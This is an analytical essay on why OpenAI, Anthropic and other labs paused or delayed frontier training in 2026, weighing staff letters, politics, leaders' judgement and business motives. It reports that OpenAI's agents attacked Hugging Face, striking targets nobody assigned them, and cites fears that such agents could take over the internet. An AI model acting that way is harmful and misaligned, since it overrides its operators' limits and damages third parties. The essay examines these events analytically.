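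The known dates don't show whether the letter influenced OpenAI's first pause. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its own technical report, and the two-week pause was over by 18 August. The pause must therefore have started by 4 August, so it could have begun before or after the letter appeared on 28 July. The letter can't have caused a pause that began before it appeared, but employees' alarm might have contributed to a later one. An internal message giving the start date would be better evidence than later interpretations.

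On the day the letter appeared, Sam Altman told a podcast audience that OpenAI might need to pace its development, according to Forkast. So he didn't get the idea from the published letter, although he may have heard about the draft or talked to worried colleagues. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he said in September that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks".

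The letter and the pauses were also reactions to the same incidents. ARY News reported that the break-ins came first, then the petition, then OpenAI's announcement. Even as an early warning, the letter wouldn't have helped a forecaster much, because OpenAI's pause may have started before it.

Staff pressure is a more promising explanation for the public statements of September. Coxon resigned on the 8th, other employees spoke out, and Amodei's essay appeared on the 12th. But the pause came eight days after the essay and had a separate, obvious trigger.

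### Voters and politicians

A majority of the public thought AI was developing too fast, and even the attack on Hugging Face seems not to have changed that majority. A shift in public opinion therefore can't explain why OpenAI stopped training in September or restarted in October.

Politicians put some pressure on the labs. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) mentioned Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action. But Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, who didn't control the Senate, and Donald Trump opposed a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump answered Amodei in September by saying "whoever wins AI wins". If labs had done what the president wanted, they would have kept going. They may have been responding to political pressure that didn't come from voters,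 because they were more afraid of the officials who had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June. A lab that fixes its own security gives the government less reason to step in.

The midterm elections can't have caused Anthropic to delay its next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that the company told investors about the delay on 26 October, eight days before the vote. Anthropic might still have expected the Democrats to win and wanted to look responsible before they took over Congress. The timing of the public announcement is easier to connect with politics, because Amodei published it with proposals for federal legislation a few weeks before the new Congress was due to meet.

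### What changed Amodei's mind?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his September call to slow down. The first was that AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer, and this had made progress "drastically faster". The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective, attacking targets that nobody had assigned them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

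He also said he hadn't wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act in the world or deceive people coherently, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among labs in democratic countries, and talks with China and other authoritarian governments.

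Amodei's argument draws on both his own judgement and the attack, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Other people saw the same attack and did not conclude that the industry should slow down. It affected him strongly because he already believed such systems could become catastrophic, but he had believed that for years without asking for slower progress.

Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic had held back the release of Mythos from February to June, before the July incidents. Amodei later said the delay had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's leaders became cautious only after public embarrassment.

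The delay announced in November is the best evidence that leaders' judgement mattered. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it had decided to require a higher standard of safety and security for its next generation of models. Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" and that the company had acted "proactively".

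If that is true, a lab can hold back without a new incident of its own. But the Hugging Face attack may still have led to the November decision indirectly, since Amodei had written two months earlier that every lab should act as if the attack had happened to it.

### The 14-day rule and the two essays of 30 November

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Safety research is exempt. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

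If a lab trained four such models a year, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capability research for 56 days of the year, a minor inconvenience. A 90-day wait would keep it out for 360 days, so researchers would nearly always have to work with the previous model. How much this slowed them would depend on how much better the new model was.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted a law with risk assessments, independent tests and audits, embedded evaluators, the limit on self-improvement and controls on the overall pace. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he preferred controls that would let regulators stop companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards.

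Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay a few hours later. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that they proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before moving past each one.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

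Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words or word fragments in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the one that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the figures are hard to compare between labs and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The article also noted that OpenAI's essay didn't say who would verify the limits or what the penalty would be for breaking them.

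The essay does help explain why pauses have been short. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards. A lab that can't tell whether others have paused has good reason to resume work quickly.

### Five labs under the same public opinion

The signature shares below come from Andrew Trask's count of the July letter.

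| Lab | Share of staff who signed | Its leader on slowing the industry | Known restraint, July to November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | Amodei proposed it | A pause of several weeks, then a delay of at least six weeks, with some releases on hold |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | Altman agreed | Two training pauses, its largest run held back, GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |
| Google | 1.9% | Hassabis agreed | No comparable pause announced |
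| Meta | Unknown (62 people) | Zuckerberg saw no need | Delayed a model called Muse, cause unclear |
| xAI | None known | Musk agreed | No comparable pause announced |

Public opinion can't explain these differences. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic was putting off its next training run while Google was releasing four Gemini 4 models, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

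The three labs with known signature shares rank in the same order for staff support and restraint, if Anthropic counts as the most restrained. This is very weak evidence that staff influenced the decisions, because the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The restraint ranking also depends on the measure used, since Anthropic announced the longest delay but OpenAI stopped work more often. And the leaders of the two labs that paused had agreed with the letter, so the comparison can't show whether they were following their staff.

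Leaders' statements don't predict the pattern well either. Hassabis and Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but their labs don't appear to have paused. Musk's own comments gave forecasters reason not to expect much from him. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

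OpenAI and Anthropic had the best-known incidents, but Amodei wrote that similar, less severe ones had happened across the industry. If other labs had incidents and carried on, then having an incident doesn't by itself explain why the labs responded differently. The seriousness of the incident, the publicity or the views of the people in charge might also have affected their responses.

Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were also ahead of most rivals. A lab with a lead can give up some of it for safety, while a lab in third place may fear that a pause would leave it too far behind to compete. The most capable models are also more likely to cause a serious break-in. These two labs had the lead, the incidents and the worried staff, so a comparison of five companies can't separate the effects of each.

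In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If that was the reason, a leader who saw no need for an industry slowdown still held back a particular model, which would suggest that incidents or test results explain the delay better than general beliefs do. But there are no test results or outside confirmation to rule out poor performance as the reason, so the case remains "unclear".

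### How much did the labs slow down?

OpenAI's two dated pauses add up to 25 days, or about 16% of the 153 days from July to November. That total overstates how much work stopped during the first pause, because smaller training runs and evaluations continued. In mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting, according to Fortune (2026). The median researcher was also using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents.

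According to Help Net Security, OpenAI said its restraint brought significant costs and delays to frontier research, and its new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Brockman said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that the company stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. OpenAI's rival Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September pause began, while OpenAI's training was still stopped.

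Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would halve that lead. The real loss is probably smaller, since Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News. The delay also affects a future model, and Anthropic kept releasing new ones to customers in the meantime, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

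Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had promised to stop. Altman wrote in September that "pacing" did not mean "stopping" and that progress would remain rapid, as Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reported. By November, the Washington Post had noted that both companies were still releasing advanced models despite calling for a slowdown, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

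### Was it good for business?

Critics have a simpler explanation, that caution is good for business. Both companies were preparing to offer shares to the public when they announced their summer pauses, and Anthropic's share sale came 11 days before Amodei's second essay. Nolan thought the two companies seemed to be competing to look the most safety-conscious without slowing so much that they lost customers.

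Tech Trenches made the most detailed case against Anthropic. It argued that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It also argued that the prospectus had listed the delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors, but after the share sale the same delay was presented as an example of leadership. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

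The prospectus also counts in Anthropic's favour, because a false statement there can bring lawsuits. Tech Trenches accepted for that reason that the company had probably moved something. Another of StanislavKrym's readers pointed to steps that a pure publicity exercise wouldn't need, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. UA.News reported that dozens of engineers had already moved and more than 100 other employees were following. Outsiders can't check those numbers either, but employees can, and a whistleblower could expose a lie about them.

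Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. This doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because the prospectus had already revealed it and MSCI was adding Anthropic to its stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the talk of slowing down had worried some start-up customers that depend on these models.

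The companies answer that they have given up money. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had sacrificed revenue or large parts of its lead "at many points", and OpenAI said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Both claims may be true, but neither company has published a figure. A sincere pause can also be profitable. Stopping to fix the problem after a break-in protects a company from lawsuits and from losing nervous customers, so even the August and September pauses don't show that the leaders put safety ahead of profit.

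Others suspect that the leading labs want rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that large labs can afford the lawyers and would write the rules, Freedom Bunker reported. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubted this, according to UA.News, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, while the argument over AI is public. The suspicion is more relevant to why Amodei published his proposals than to why OpenAI stopped training after a break-in.

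### After 30 November

The blogger thezvi welcomed parts of Amodei's plan but doubted that voluntary promises would last. He wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs had let outside evaluators in, but without the full employee-like access the labs had promised. This limited access weakens the best available check on a pause. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. A clear answer would show how much of Amodei's objection is about rivals rather than the benefits of AI.

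Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Nolan in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. The waiting period is a step in that direction because it has a fixed length and applies to every new frontier model. But Anthropic decides which models count and which research qualifies as safety work.

Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. A second delay would be stronger evidence of his judgement than the first, because Anthropic would have shareholders to answer to and Google would be releasing new models. If pretraining starts on time, outsiders will have to take Anthropic's word that the work was finished, unless the evaluators inside the company can confirm it.
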